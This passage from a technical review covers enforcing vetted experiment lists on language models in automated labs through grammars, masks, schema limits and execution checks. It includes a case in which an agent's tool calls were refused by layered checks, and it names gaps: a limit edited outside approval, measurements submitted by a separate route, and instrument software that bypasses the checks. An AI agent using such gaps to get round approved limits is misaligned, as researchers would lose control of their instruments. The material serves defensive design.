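| Reading a proposal | Directly | Directly | Only with the table |
| Auditing | Covers values but not combinations | Requires understanding how the rules interact | Possible row by row |

The compactness of branching rules is also their main risk. Someone who adds a base to the rule `mild_base` changes one line and approves 104 experiments, including some in solvents they may not have considered. In a table, the same change adds 104 rows. Reviewing them is tedious, but a reviewer can do it in a spreadsheet without knowing grammar notation, delete one row without affecting the others, and compare two versions line by line.

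A bare identifier such as "E117" doesn't describe the experiment, so the prompt has to include the whole table. If the model writes E171 instead of E117, it proposes a different approved experiment, and the mask can't detect the mistake. Using the row's own text as the identifier, such as "THF K2CO3 B 40", avoids these problems. The engine stores the 480 strings as a prefix tree, and a person can read each proposal without looking it up.

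For a list of this size, it makes sense to keep the table as the approved document and have a program generate the grammar from it. The program can then expand the grammar and check that it produces exactly the rows in the table.

This stops working when the list gets too long. Even an engine specialized for flat lists handles only tens of thousands of entries, and commercial interfaces may set much lower limits. For spaces as large as Sin and colleagues' or the one at Liverpool, the approved document has to contain the rules instead of the full list.

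### Temperatures and amounts

The example treats temperature as a choice among five labels. To the engine, "60" is just a string, like "toluene". The alternative is a bounded number, such as any whole number of degrees from 25 to 100. JSON Schema has keywords for a minimum and a maximum, but a mask works on characters, so the engine has to turn the bounds into digit patterns:

- a 2 followed by a digit from 5 to 9
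- a digit from 3 to 9 followed by any digit
- the digits 100

These patterns cover 76 temperatures. If THF and 2-MeTHF may go up to 60 °C and the other solvents up to 100 °C, the number of experiments rises from 480 to 6,912. The table becomes more than 14 times as long, while the branching grammar hardly grows because only its two temperature rules change.

Bounds also allow values that no one has considered individually. A chemist who accepts a range of 25 to 60 °C assumes that if both endpoints are acceptable, so is every temperature between them. This is usually reasonable for temperature, but less so for a pair of amounts, because each can be acceptable on its own while their ratio is wrong.

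According to BayBE's guide, the package keeps the rows of a table when a user builds a discrete search space from it. If the user declares the same columns continuous, the package instead creates the smallest box that contains all the points. For the points (0, −1), (1, 0) and (2, 1), the box spans 0 to 2 in the first column and −1 to 1 in the second, so it also includes (2, −1), which is far from all three rows. A vetted list passed to an optimizer this way would become a product of ranges, the continuous version of separate enums.

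A grammar for numbers needs some further decisions:

- **Decimal places.** Without a limit, the range from 25 to 100 contains infinitely many strings, such as 60.000001. The list is then no longer finite, and neither is the guarantee that generation ends. One decimal place gives 751 values.
- **Spelling.** JSON treats 60, 60.0 and 6e1 as the same number, but a grammar sees three strings. Allowing only one form makes it easier to recognize experiments that the laboratory has already run.
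- **Units.** The grammar can include "°C" or "mL" as fixed text after the number, or the field name can state the unit. The model then has no opportunity to answer in other units.

In most laboratories a grid is the better default, because the equipment can rarely resolve small differences. The Liverpool system, for example, added liquids only in steps of 0.25 mL, which gives 21 possible volumes from 0 to 5 mL. Only the proposals need to stay on the grid. BayBE accepts a measurement at 2.12 in a search space that contains only 1, 2 and 5, so the optimizer can still use off-grid data.

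### Grammars rebuilt before each proposal

A list that was right on Monday may contain experiments on Tuesday that the laboratory has already run or can't run for lack of a reagent. The software can remove these and compile a new grammar before it asks for the next proposal. If V is the vetted list, D the experiments already done and O those that need something out of stock, the list for the next step is

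L = V \ (D ∪ O)

where the backslash means "without". It is safest to compute L from V every time instead of editing the previous grammar. When a missing catalyst arrives, its experiments return automatically, and whatever the stock records say, L never contains anything outside V. New experiments can enter only through a change to V itself, which requires a new review.

*CARE* (Liu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) uses a shrinking list of this kind for reaction optimization. If Cₜ is the set of remaining conditions and the system chooses aₜ, the next set is Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ \ {aₜ}. The language model writes a small program that scores the remaining conditions, rather than writing the experiment itself. Other software then chooses between a candidate based on those scores and one from conventional numerical methods. This also confines every choice to the list, without a mask.

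The encoding affects how easy the removals are. If catalyst B runs out, the branching grammar loses one string and the list falls from 480 to 360. Removing a single completed experiment is more awkward. Suppose it used toluene, potassium carbonate and catalyst A at 60 °C. The third branch no longer allows every combination of its parts, so it has to split into four:

- anisole with everything (100 experiments)
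- toluene with the other four bases (80)
- toluene and potassium carbonate with the other three catalysts (15)
- toluene, potassium carbonate and catalyst A at the other four temperatures (4)

After thirty experiments nobody would want to maintain such a grammar by hand. In a table, each removal deletes one row.

A laboratory may still want to keep a few completed experiments in the list of options, because chemists repeat experiments to find out how much the results vary. The optimization package Atlas, from the University of Toronto, lets users mark experiments as pending so that the optimizer doesn't recommend one that is still running (Hickman, Sim and colleagues, 2025).

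The quick updates in XGrammar-2 can add strings but not remove them, so removing an option means rebuilding the grammar, which takes time. In *WGRAMMAR* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), one workload needed more than 120 seconds before the first token with the Outlines engine and more than 2.7 seconds with XGrammar, compared with about half a second without constraints. The paper's own engine compiles the fixed parts of a format in advance and fills in the changing parts for each request, which reduced this delay by a factor of up to 250. In a laboratory, the field names and units would be fixed, and the list of remaining experiments would change. Even a two-minute delay would be tolerable between reactions that last hours.

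Rebuilding the grammar can also enforce rules about a whole batch. Sin and colleagues' platform could heat one batch to at most four temperatures, and they limited it to two. They compared two ways of enforcing the limit. The simpler method lets the optimizer choose freely until two temperatures have come up, then restricts the remaining experiments to those. The second selects the most promising temperatures first, then looks for the best conditions at them. In simulations, the two did about equally well with two temperatures per batch, but the simpler method consistently did worse with one, since the first experiment fixes the temperature for all the others. A grammar rebuilt after each proposal works like the simpler method. To imitate the second method, the software would first prompt the model for the temperatures alone, then build a grammar that allows only those.

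### Known constraints in chemistry optimizers

Classical optimizers long had the same problem as separate enums. *Bayesian optimization with known experimental and design constraints for chemistry applications* (Hickman, Aldeghi and colleagues, 2022) starts from the premise that most available tools assumed access to the full Cartesian product of options. If a user set the temperature range to 10–100 °C because water allows it, the optimizer applied the same range to THF, which boils at 66 °C. The paper calls restrictions like THF's lower temperature limit known constraints, because the chemist can state them before the campaign begins. They may come from physics, hardware, safety concerns or preference.

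Hickman and colleagues extended their optimizer Gryffin to accept a constraint function c(x), a piece of ordinary code that takes a complete experiment x and reports whether it is feasible. The optimizer then looks for the best x among those that pass. It does so in two steps:

1. It draws random points from the full space and discards those that fail c(x), until it has enough.
2. It improves each remaining point through small changes that raise its expected usefulness. For categories such as solvents, it rejects any change that would fail c(x). For continuous values, it stops as soon as a step would leave the feasible region.

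Another version uses a genetic algorithm that combines and mutates points and moves any infeasible offspring back to the edge of the feasible region. All the methods in the benchmarks obeyed the constraints.

Discarding random points becomes slow when few of them are feasible, and Hickman and colleagues advise against very small feasible regions, such as those below 1% of the space. The 480 experiments would cause no difficulty because they make up 80% of all possible combinations of their options. By contrast, a dataset that comes with Atlas contains 2,121 catalysts, each made of up to four of six metals in steps of 10%. Choosing each metal's percentage independently from 11 levels would allow 11⁶, or about 1.77 million, combinations. Only about 0.1% of these are in the dataset, mainly because the percentages have to add up to 100.

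Current packages therefore offer ready-made constraints for common cases. Atlas accepts any Python function that returns true or false, and has built-in constraints for compositions, orderings and batches. BoFire, which companies including BASF and Evonik developed for their own laboratories, describes a problem as a set of inputs, outputs and constraints. *BoFire* (Dürholt, Asche and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a chemist who mixes paints from 20 compounds, may use at most five in each paint, and must test each batch at a single temperature. The package has a separate type of constraint for each of these rules.

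BoFire can save the entire definition as JSON, so a laboratory could generate a grammar from the same file and hold the optimizer and the language model to the same rules. Rules written as free-form code are harder to share this way. According to BayBE's *Constraints*, the package allows custom filter functions but can't save a search space that contains one. It also can't currently apply a constraint that mixes discrete and continuous parameters, so the rule about THF and high temperatures would work in BayBE only if temperature were limited to a set of discrete values.

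### Rules that are awkward to write as a grammar

A constraint function checks a complete experiment, whereas a mask has to determine after each token whether any acceptable completion remains. For a small finite space, a program can derive the mask from the function by generating all 600 combinations, running the function on each, and building a prefix tree from the 480 that pass. A grammar can therefore express any yes-or-no rule over a finite list, though its size and readability vary.

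The most common difficulty is arithmetic across several fields. One of Hickman and colleagues' test problems has two liquids flowing into a reactor, each at up to 200 µL per minute. Their combined flow must be more than 10 and less than 310 µL per minute, and each must flow at less than twice the rate of the other. One line of code can check this. On a grid with steps of 10 µL per minute, 145 of the 441 pairs are acceptable, and a grammar needs a separate list of second flow rates for almost every value of the first. BayBE's documentation has a harder example, in which the square root of the temperature times the cube of the pressure must not exceed 5.6. The only practical way to put this in a grammar is to have a program compute which grid points are acceptable.

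An automaton can enforce a limit on a sum with relatively few states. To keep the Liverpool liquids within 5 mL, it only has to track the running total, which has 21 possible values. It therefore needs at most 21 states after each of the thirteen liquids, or 273 plus a starting state, to cover all 573 million mixtures. Each further rule that depends on several fields multiplies the number of states. If the automaton also has to count the ingredients used so far, it may need up to ten times as many. A program can easily generate such a grammar, but a chemist would learn little from reading it.

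The same mixture of ingredients can be listed in more than one order, such as toluene and THF or THF and toluene. BayBE has one constraint that removes reordered duplicates and another that stops the same solvent from filling two slots. In the paint example, which allows up to five compounds from 20, a grammar that accepts any order needs a separate state for each of the 6,196 possible sets of up to four compounds already listed, because each set allows different continuations. If the grammar requires alphabetical order, it needs to track only the last compound and the number so far, which takes fewer than 100 states. This rule prevents both repetitions and reorderings.

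Some constraints apply across several experiments, such as BayBE's example of a batch that may use no more than 100 mL of a solvent in total. If the model proposes one experiment at a time, the software can subtract what earlier proposals have used and rebuild the grammar. If the model writes a plate of 96 experiments in one output, the grammar has to keep track of the total across the whole output.

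Rules can also conflict, leaving no solution. BoFire's *nchoosek constraint* describes a mixture in which a limit on the number of ingredients sets two amounts to zero while another rule requires their sum to be at least 0.1. A compiler that works out the complete list removes such cases before generation starts. An engine that applies each rule separately may reach a dead end partway through a proposal, as Maninger and colleagues' engine sometimes did.

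A mask can't express mild preferences either. Hickman and colleagues distinguish hard constraints, which allow no measurement outside the feasible region, from soft constraints, which steer an optimizer away from unpromising regions without forbidding them. A grammar can impose only hard constraints, so a chemist's preference to avoid an expensive catalyst without ruling it out belongs in the prompt.

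The same applies to constraints that nobody knows in advance, such as conditions under which a synthesis fails. Atlas can learn these during a campaign by training a classifier on successful and failed experiments, which makes the optimizer less likely to choose conditions that will probably fail. A language model can take past failures into account if they appear in its prompt, but the grammar will keep allowing the conditions that failed until someone removes them from the list.

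## Where enforcement fails and what a check at the instrument adds

The proof that a masked model stays on the list assumes that the engine compiles the list correctly and applies the mask at every step. A laboratory can test both assumptions if it runs its own model. If it uses a commercial model over the internet, the provider runs the engine, so the laboratory has to rely on the provider's documentation.

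### What hosted services guarantee

OpenAI, which develops the GPT models, and Anthropic, which develops Claude, both let users attach a JSON schema to a request. OpenAI promises that responses will always follow the schema, so the model can't omit a required field or invent an enum value. Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, a guide for developers, makes a similar promise. There are some exceptions:

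- **Refusals.** Either company's model may decline a request for safety reasons, and the refusal doesn't have to follow the schema. OpenAI puts it in a separate field. Anthropic gives it a special stop reason but returns the same status code as for a successful request, so software that looks only for error codes will miss it.
- **Cut-off outputs.** If the response reaches the token limit, it may be incomplete. Both services flag this.
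- **Capitalization.** Anthropic doesn't guarantee the capitalization of enum values. If the list contains "Conversation topic 3", the model may return "Conversation Topic 3", with no error and no special stop reason.

Anthropic recommends ignoring case when comparing enum values and avoiding values that differ only in capitalization. This works for the list of 480 experiments, because "THF K2CO3 B 40" still matches only one row if the B comes back in lowercase. A list that includes both "1 M" (one mole per litre of solution) and "1 m" (one mole per kilogram of solvent) needs more care, because ignoring case would make the two identical. The letter in each follows a space, which is where Anthropic says capitalization changes typically occur.

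Both services also support only part of JSON Schema and limit its size:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum and maximum for numbers | Yes, except in fine-tuned models | No |
| Enum size | 1,000 values in the whole schema; 15,000 characters in one enum of text values if it has more than 250 | Limited only through the size of the compiled grammar |
| Alternatives (anyOf) | Not at the top level | In up to 16 fields, counting those that allow several types |
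| Optional fields | None, but a field may allow an empty value | Up to 24 |
| Response to an unsupported feature | Error | Error |

The 480 experiments fit into a single OpenAI enum. The longest rows, such as "toluene Na2CO3 B 100", have 20 characters, so the whole list has at most 9,600. The version that allows every whole degree has 6,912 rows, which is far too many, but it needs only 220 enum values if it is written as three branches. OpenAI doesn't accept alternatives at the top level, so the branches have to go inside a field of their own.

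A schema can't specify a temperature range as a minimum and maximum for Claude or for a fine-tuned OpenAI model, meaning one that a company has trained further on its own data. It can instead list the 76 whole-degree temperatures from 25 to 100 °C.

Anthropic stores a compiled grammar for 24 hours after its last use, but any change to the schema's structure requires a new compilation. A laboratory that removes completed experiments from the schema before each proposal will therefore wait for a compilation every time. The wait is limited to 180 seconds, after which compilation times out.

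Very large schemas can fail completely. *ExtractBench* (2026) tested the structured-output modes of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on extracting data from documents. With a 369-field schema for company financial filings, none of the outputs was valid. A single experiment needs only a few fields, but a plate of 96 experiments with four separate fields each would need 384, so requesting the experiments one at a time is safer.

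A schema also forces the model to answer even when no answer fits. OpenAI warns that the model may make something up if the input has nothing to do with the schema. Adding an entry such as "no suitable experiment" to the vetted list can avoid this. The laboratory's software treats that entry as a request for help.

*Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) notes that how strictly a service enforces a schema varies by vendor and version. A laboratory should therefore repeat its tests whenever it changes models.

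### Strict and ordinary tool calls

Laboratory agents usually act through tool calls. The developer describes a function, such as `submit_experiment`, and the model writes a request to run it with particular arguments. Every tool has a schema for its arguments, but the service doesn't necessarily enforce it.

In an ordinary function call, the schema only guides the model, much like a list of permitted chemicals in the prompt. OpenAI's function calls always run in JSON mode, which ensures that the arguments are valid JSON but not that they match the schema, so a call can still name an unlisted solvent. The developer has to set the `strict` option to true to enforce the schema. Anthropic offers the same option, which covers tool names as well as arguments.

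In Anthropic's API, a schema for the model's answer doesn't apply to the tool calls it makes along the way. A laboratory could therefore constrain the final report but mistakenly leave the call that starts the reaction unconstrained.

Anthropic also allows at most 20 strict tools per request. The microscope-control server in dos Reis and Dravid's *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills* (2026) has 30 tools, so a request that included them all would have to leave at least ten non-strict. Anthropic suggests using strict mode for tools where a violation would cause real problems. In a laboratory, those are the tools that can start or change an experiment, while a literature search tool can stay non-strict.

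### Rejected rules and ignored rules

When an engine can't enforce part of a schema, it can either reject the whole schema with an error or drop the rule and continue. An error alerts the laboratory before the campaign starts, but a dropped rule may go unnoticed for a long time. Suppose a schema limits reactions in THF to 60 °C and the engine ignores the limit. The model will usually stay below 60 °C anyway, because its training reflects THF's boiling point of 66 °C. But if it eventually proposes 85 °C, the mask won't block it.

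OpenAI and Anthropic return an error in such cases, but other engines vary. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, tested six engines on a collection of nearly 10,000 schemas from real software. They recorded how many schemas each engine accepted and how often the resulting output was valid. Dividing the second number by the first gives the compliance rate, which shows how far a user can rely on an engine once it has accepted a schema. These are the results for 1,976 schemas of medium size, with 30 to 100 fields:

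| Engine | Schemas accepted | Valid outputs | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (model alone) | 100% | 38% | 38% |
| Guidance | 79% | 69% | 87% |
| llama.cpp | 77% | 57% | 74% |
| XGrammar | 79% | 52% | 66% |
| Outlines | 72% | 29% | 40% |
| OpenAI | 13% | 12% | 92% |

The open-source engines ran with a small, one-billion-parameter Llama model and OpenAI's engine ran with the company's own model, so their shares of valid outputs are not directly comparable. OpenAI accepted few schemas but produced valid output for nearly all of them. This policy is better for a vetted list, because a developer can rewrite a rejected schema.

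An engine can have a low compliance rate because it runs out of time, without letting invalid output through. Outlines' failures were mostly timeouts. It often needed between 40 seconds and 10 minutes for common features, including enums, and the researchers stopped each generation after 40 seconds.

Geng and colleagues used the official JSON Schema Test Suite to separate these kinds of failure. Its test cases fall into 45 categories, and each case pairs a schema with examples that an engine should allow or block. The table counts the categories in which each failure occurred at least once.

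| Engine | Schema rejected | Valid example blocked | Invalid example allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlines | 42 | 16 | 8 |
| llama.cpp | 37 | 18 | 7 |
| XGrammar | 3 | 5 | 38 |
| Guidance | 25 | 7 | 1 |

XGrammar rejected almost nothing, but in 38 of the 45 categories it allowed output that broke the schema. Guidance rejected far more and allowed invalid output in only one category. Of these failures, only allowing invalid output can let a model choose an option outside the vetted list.

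These engine versions date from early 2025, so the ranking may have changed, but coverage is still incomplete. *DConstrain* (2026) deals with diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. It reports that 18.6% of schemas failed. About three quarters of the failures came from features that the compiler didn't support or couldn't verify, and nearly all the rest came from limits on time, memory or size.

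In 178 cases the problem was the keyword oneOf, which requires exactly one of several alternatives to match. The compiler couldn't prove that the alternatives excluded one another. Branching rules for solvents can use anyOf instead, which requires only that at least one alternative match.

When the list is finite, a laboratory that runs its own engine can test the engine by feeding in all 600 combinations from the earlier example and checking that it allows 480 and blocks 120. This doesn't require a language model. The test should also include some unlisted solvents and misspelled names, since the 600 combinations contain only approved values.

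### Validation with retries

Software can also let the model write freely, validate the finished text, and ask for another attempt if the text is invalid. *Good-Enough Structured Generation* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, NeurIPS 2025) compared this approach with masking on 9,558 schemas from Geng and colleagues' collection. The model had up to five retries. In one version it started again, and in the other it received the validator's error message.

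| Model | Method | Schemas with valid output | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | Provider's structured output | 50.2% | 1.7 s |
| | Retries without feedback | 94% | 4.1 s |
| | Retries with feedback | 94% | 3.6 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Provider's structured output | 77.9% | 1.9 s |
| | Retries without feedback | 97% | 3.2 s |
| | Retries with feedback | 98% | 3.1 s |

According to *Good-Enough Structured Generation*, the higher coverage typically adds 1 to 3 seconds per schema. Even the first attempt without a mask was valid for 86% of schemas with GPT-5 nano and 91% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

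After all the retries, GPT-5 nano still had no valid output for 6% of schemas. If it had failed at random 14% of the time, the chance of six failures in a row would have been 0.14⁶, or less than one in 100,000. Some schemas are evidently much harder for the model than others, and retrying alone doesn't help much with those. Feedback did help, raising the model's coverage from 87% to 92% on the largest schemas, which have more than 500 fields.

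The 50% figure counts schemas that the service doesn't support as failures, so it doesn't mean that half of the masked outputs broke their schema. The result therefore has little bearing on a list of experiments that needs only enums and a few alternatives. Lee and colleagues also point out that a context-free grammar can't express some parts of JSON Schema, such as certain conditions that link fields, but this limit doesn't affect a finite list.

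The validator does carry over to chemistry. Like the constraint functions in Hickman and colleagues' optimizer, it can check a complete proposal against any rule written as code. Its guarantee is as firm as a mask's, provided the laboratory runs only proposals that have passed. With a validator, however, the model may use up its retries without producing a valid proposal.

### A check that covers more routes

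An execution check applies this kind of validation between the proposal and the instrument. For example, Dos Reis and Dravid's server accepts requests to control an electron microscope and compares every argument with fixed limits, such as a tilt between −80° and +80° and an exposure between 0.001 and 60 seconds. Language models produce well-formed requests with impossible values, such as a tilt of 95° or a negative exposure. The server returns an error that identifies the faulty field, and the request never reaches the microscope's control software.

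Dos Reis and Dravid have reported tests only on a simulator. They call the result bounded execution, not safety, because it doesn't replace hardware interlocks or human approval.

A mask controls only the text that a particular model writes while a particular engine is masking it. An experiment can reach the robot in other ways:

- The model refuses or writes something unreadable, and the software substitutes an experiment of its own, as in one of Cissé and colleagues' simulated campaigns.
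- An agent uses an ordinary tool call, or writes a script that sends commands to the instrument.
- The laboratory switches to another model, and the new engine ignores part of the schema.
- A proposal waits in a queue while the list changes.
- A person or an optimizer enters an experiment.

If all of these requests have to pass through the same software before the instrument acts, one check covers them all, no matter who or what wrote them. *HEPTAPOD* (2025), a system for running particle-physics calculations, similarly checks the arguments of each tool call in its own process, whichever language model wrote them.

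The check can also be much simpler than a constrained-decoding engine. For 480 experiments, it only has to look up the proposal in the table of approved rows and reject it if it isn't there. A chemist with some programming experience can read the few lines of code this takes, but few chemists could verify that an engine correctly handles every token in a vocabulary of 128,000.

### Twelve refusals in a Toronto campaign

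Liu and colleagues recorded what such checks stopped in a real campaign at the University of Toronto. The reaction joins two molecules of p-toluidine to make an azo dye. The plate had 28 wells, with six oxidant systems at four concentrations each and four controls. People mixed the chemicals. The agent, which used Claude Opus 5, chose which well to measure next and then interpreted the result. The measuring instrument separates a mixture and identifies its components by mass.

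The agent drafted the campaign's limits from the researcher's requirements. They covered the objective, the measure of success, the instrument method, the injection volume, the number of injections and the allowed wells. The researcher approved them once and separately switched on agent execution. After that, the agent could submit measurements without asking each time, but every request had to pass several checks:

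1. On the laboratory server, the agent's software checked the arguments, the approved limits, the method, the execution switch and the emergency stop.
2. The backend confirmed that the sample existed and that the researcher had access to the project, and it created a record of the measurement.
3. A service on the instrument's own computer reserved the instrument and checked its state, the queue and the list of approved methods.
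4. After submission, the software checked right away whether the measurement had failed to start.

The agent made 465 tool calls in the campaign's main chat room. The software refused or deferred 12 of them:

| Reason | Requests | Where the software stopped them |
|---|---|---|
| Agent execution was switched off | 1 | Laboratory server |
| The campaign already existed | 2 | Laboratory server |
| The agent repeated an identical call | 3 | Laboratory server |
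| The well was already in the queue | 3 | Laboratory server |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 | Instrument computer |
| The instrument's queue was full | 1 | Instrument computer |

All 12 refusals came in the first 52 minutes, and the agent adjusted to them. For example, when agent execution was off, it posted its request in the chat room for the researcher to review. Later it worked for almost eight and a half hours without a message from the researcher, submitting 13 wells and analysing 16 results.

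The checks were useful against duplicates and conflicts, but no request used an unapproved method, so the list of approved methods never blocked anything. The campaign also stayed within its injection limit. Liu and colleagues' data can't show how often an agent would request a method outside an approved list over many campaigns.

A grammar rebuilt before each call could have prevented some of the refusals, for instance by leaving out wells already in the queue. But another session can reserve the instrument after the model has written its request, so only a check at execution can reliably catch conflicts over the instrument.

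In the same campaign, a direct edit outside the approval step raised the injection limit from 20 to 30. The campaign then used exactly 20 injections, so it stayed within the original limit. But the software would have enforced whatever limit the edit set, even 300, and so would a mask compiled from the same record. To prevent this, a laboratory could store a digital fingerprint of the approved limits and check the current record against it before each submission. Any later change to the limits would then require a new approval.

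The limit didn't count every injection either. Before the researcher approved the campaign, the agent had submitted 11 individual measurements by a separate route. These, one injection of pure solvent and the 20 injections in the campaign make a total of 32. A limit meant to protect an instrument or conserve a scarce reagent should be enforced at a point that every injection passes through, whatever its route.

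Even the service on the instrument's computer didn't cover every way to start a measurement. It later refused another request because the instrument was running under the manufacturer's own software, which lets people start measurements without going through the agent's checks.

Potassium permanganate gave the most product, and the best wells of the other oxidants reached at most about 8% of its signal. Chemists confirmed the product's identity, and an independent analysis of the data supported the agent's choice of the best condition.

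Because the agent eventually measured every well, Liu and colleagues ran 23 further campaigns on the stored data to see how it would choose under tighter limits on injections. The agent found the best well in every campaign that allowed eight or more injections, typically at about the seventh. In the one campaign that allowed all 28, it worked through the plate in order and reached the best well only at the 21st. This was a single run, but it suggests that the limit can change how the agent searches as well as how long it searches.

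The researchers did not test the emergency stop during the physical campaign. Their checks also don't assess whether an experiment is chemically hazardous.

### Steps that are dangerous only in combination

Checking each request separately can repeat the problem of separate enums. Suppose a robot has one tool for adding solids and another for adding liquids. A request to add sodium hydride is acceptable on its own, and so is a request to add DMF, so the software may approve both and let the robot make the mixture that the chemist wanted to rule out. Strict tool calls have the same problem unless the software rebuilds the schema after each step to account for what is already in the vial.

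Strickland, Vijeta and colleagues (2026), in *Talk Freely, Execute Strictly*, propose checking the whole workflow before any of it runs. The researcher and the model can discuss ideas freely, but their conversation cannot start anything. The software runs only a complete specification that has passed validation, which includes a check of the dependencies between steps. In the example, the specification would list both the sodium hydride and the DMF, so the software could apply the rule against using them together. A person can also inspect the specification before approving it, and the laboratory can keep it as a record of what ran.

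Strickland and colleagues developed the proposal from interviews with 18 experts from ten industrial organizations, who wanted both easy conversation and reproducible execution. The experts came from the professional network of Intellegens, which employs most of the authors, so they may be unusually interested in machine learning. Strickland and colleagues also rated 20 existing systems and found none that scored high on both ease of conversation and reproducibility. They have not yet tested their design empirically.

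Checking everything in advance works well when the steps of a recipe are known. It is harder when a later step depends on an earlier measurement. The laboratory then has to validate each part once its details are known, and include the steps already taken in that check.

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mozi*, put checks between the stages of a workflow that searches for drug candidates entirely by computer. Their system restricts each agent to the tools for its role, so an agent that searches the literature can't start a compute-heavy simulation. This restriction works like a mask on whole tools, although a debugging mode makes all of them available again.

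Between steps, Mozi's software checks the data, for example to confirm that a protein structure is complete before a simulation uses it. It can also pause so that an expert can approve a result, correct it or return to an earlier stage. In a test on Parkinson's disease, an expert located the binding site from the position of a known molecule instead of using the software's method.

Cao and colleagues report persistent errors in agents based on open models, which often misnamed arguments, added parameters that don't exist or supplied the wrong type of data. After a call failed, the agents tended to repeat it and sometimes got stuck in a loop. A check can stop each of these calls, but the agent still has to produce a correct one.

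### What masking still saves

Masking can prevent most of these malformed calls, just as it eliminated invented arguments in Maninger and colleagues' tests. If every proposal has to pass an execution check anyway, the main reason to use a mask is that fewer proposals fail the check, so the model needs fewer retries and the robot is less likely to stand idle overnight.

The benefit is largest for small models. Dos Reis and Dravid note that many facilities don't allow the computer that controls an instrument to connect to the internet, so these facilities need a model that runs on site. In dos Reis and Dravid's tests, all 120 checks that didn't involve a language model passed every time. Of the 15 that used a small local model, 12 to 15 passed, depending on the run. The small Llama model produced valid output for 38% of Geng and colleagues' medium-sized schemas without a mask and for 69% with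 Guidance.

A mask also helps when a laboratory uses its own codes or notation. Most models write JSON well because it is common in training data, but Lee and colleagues expect masking to remain useful for unfamiliar formats, and for applications that need a quick answer or allow only one attempt.

Masking can make generation faster. When the grammar allows only one continuation, such as the name of the next field, an engine can insert it without running the model. In Geng and colleagues' tests with function-call schemas, the Guidance engine reduced the median time per token from 15.4 to 6.4 milliseconds.

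With a capable hosted model and a simple list, a mask may prevent only an occasional retry. It is sensible to rely on the execution check to block unlisted experiments and use the mask to reduce the number of proposals that fail the check. As long as the check looks up proposals directly in the approved table, a bug in the grammar compiler can't make the robot run an unlisted experiment. If the table contains a dangerous experiment, however, the mask and the check will both allow it.

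## How masking changes which listed option the model picks

A mask and an execution check both keep proposals on the list, but neither ranks the entries. The model's probabilities determine which entry it proposes, and masking distorts those probabilities. A masked model can pick one listed base most often even though, without the mask, it would name another listed base more than five times as often as the first.

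### The choice without the unlisted options

The four bases on the list are sodium carbonate, sodium acetate, potassium carbonate and potassium phosphate. Suppose a model without a mask begins with "sodium" 60% of the time and "potassium" 40% of the time. (These numbers are invented and differ from the earlier ones.) After "sodium", it writes "hydride" 90% of the time, "carbonate" 6% and "acetate" 4%. After "potassium", it writes "carbonate" 50% of the time, "phosphate" 30% and "tert-butoxide" 20%. Sodium hydride and potassium tert-butoxide are not on the list.

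The natural target is to drop the unlisted bases and rescale the others so that they add up to 1. If P(w) is the probability that the model writes the complete text w without a mask, and L is the list, then the target for each listed w is

Q(w) = P(w) / Σ P(w′), with the sum running over every w′ in L.

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, define the target this way. For the four bases it looks like this:

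| Base | On the list | Without a mask | With a mask | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium hydride | No | 54% | 0% | 0% |
| Sodium carbonate | Yes | 3.6% | 36% | 9.5% |
| Sodium acetate | Yes | 2.4% | 24% | 6.3% |
| Potassium carbonate | Yes | 20% | 25% | 52.6% |
| Potassium phosphate | Yes | 12% | 15% | 31.6% |
| Potassium tert-butoxide | No | 8% | 0% | 0% |

The listed bases have a combined probability of 38%, so the target probability of each is its original probability divided by 0.38. Potassium carbonate has the highest target probability, but the masked model picks sodium carbonate most often.

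The model gives "sodium" a 60% probability as the first token, and nearly all of that comes from sodium hydride, which is not on the list. The mask can't block "sodium", because two listed bases, sodium carbonate and sodium acetate, begin with it. It blocks "hydride" at the next step, so those two bases end up with the full 60%, although their combined target probability is 16%.

Lowering the temperature makes this worse. At temperature zero the model always takes the most likely allowed token, so it writes "sodium" and then "carbonate" every time.

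These proposals are all on the list, so the harm is wasted experiments. A model that mostly outputs sodium hydride is probably responding to a reaction that needs a strong base, but in about a quarter of cases the mask changes the output to sodium acetate, the weakest base on the list.

Rejection sampling lets the model write freely and starts over whenever the result is not on the list, which gives exactly the target distribution. In the example, 38% of attempts succeed, so it takes 2.6 attempts on average. If the listed bases had a combined probability of only 1%, it would take an average of 100. Park and colleagues consider the method impractical for restrictive grammars. It is exact only if each attempt starts from the original prompt, because adding a validator's error message changes the prompt and therefore the probabilities.

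### The exact correction

A mask takes no account of how likely the model is to finish on the list after each allowed token. Let h(x) be the probability that the model, writing freely from the text x, finishes with a listed entry. Alpay and Senturk show that the right probability for the next token v is

Q(v | x) = p(v | x) · h(xv) / h(x)

where p(v | x) is the model's ordinary probability and xv is the text with v added.

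After "sodium", the model's chance of completing a listed option is 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.1. After "potassium", it is 0.8. Before the first token, it is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.38. The corrected probability of "sodium" is 0.6 × 0.1 / 0.38, or 16%, which leaves 84% for "potassium". The second token needs no further correction here, because each allowed word completes a listed option. Potassium carbonate gets 0.84 × 0.625, which is the 53% in the table.

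Alpay and Senturk prove that masking gives exactly the right probabilities at a given step if and only if every allowed token has the same chance of leading to a listed option. Otherwise, the odds between two allowed tokens are off by the ratio of those chances. In the example, that ratio is 0.8 / 0.1, so masking makes the odds of "sodium" against "potassium" eight times too high.

This suggests putting the list in the prompt as well as in the mask, which is easy to do. A capable model will then rarely leave the list, so h will be close to 1 everywhere. If every allowed token leaves at least a 95% chance of finishing on the list, the odds at that step are off by no more than about 5%.

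Removing completed experiments from the list can bring the distortion back mid-campaign. Suppose the best result so far came from toluene, potassium carbonate and catalyst A at 60 °C, and the model still puts most of its probability on that experiment. If the grammar puts temperature last, the model writes the same solvent, base and catalyst again, and the mask blocks only the "60", so it proposes the same mixture at 40 or 85 °C. The temperature changes only because it comes last, though the new proposal may well be a sensible next experiment.

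### ASAp and the binary strings

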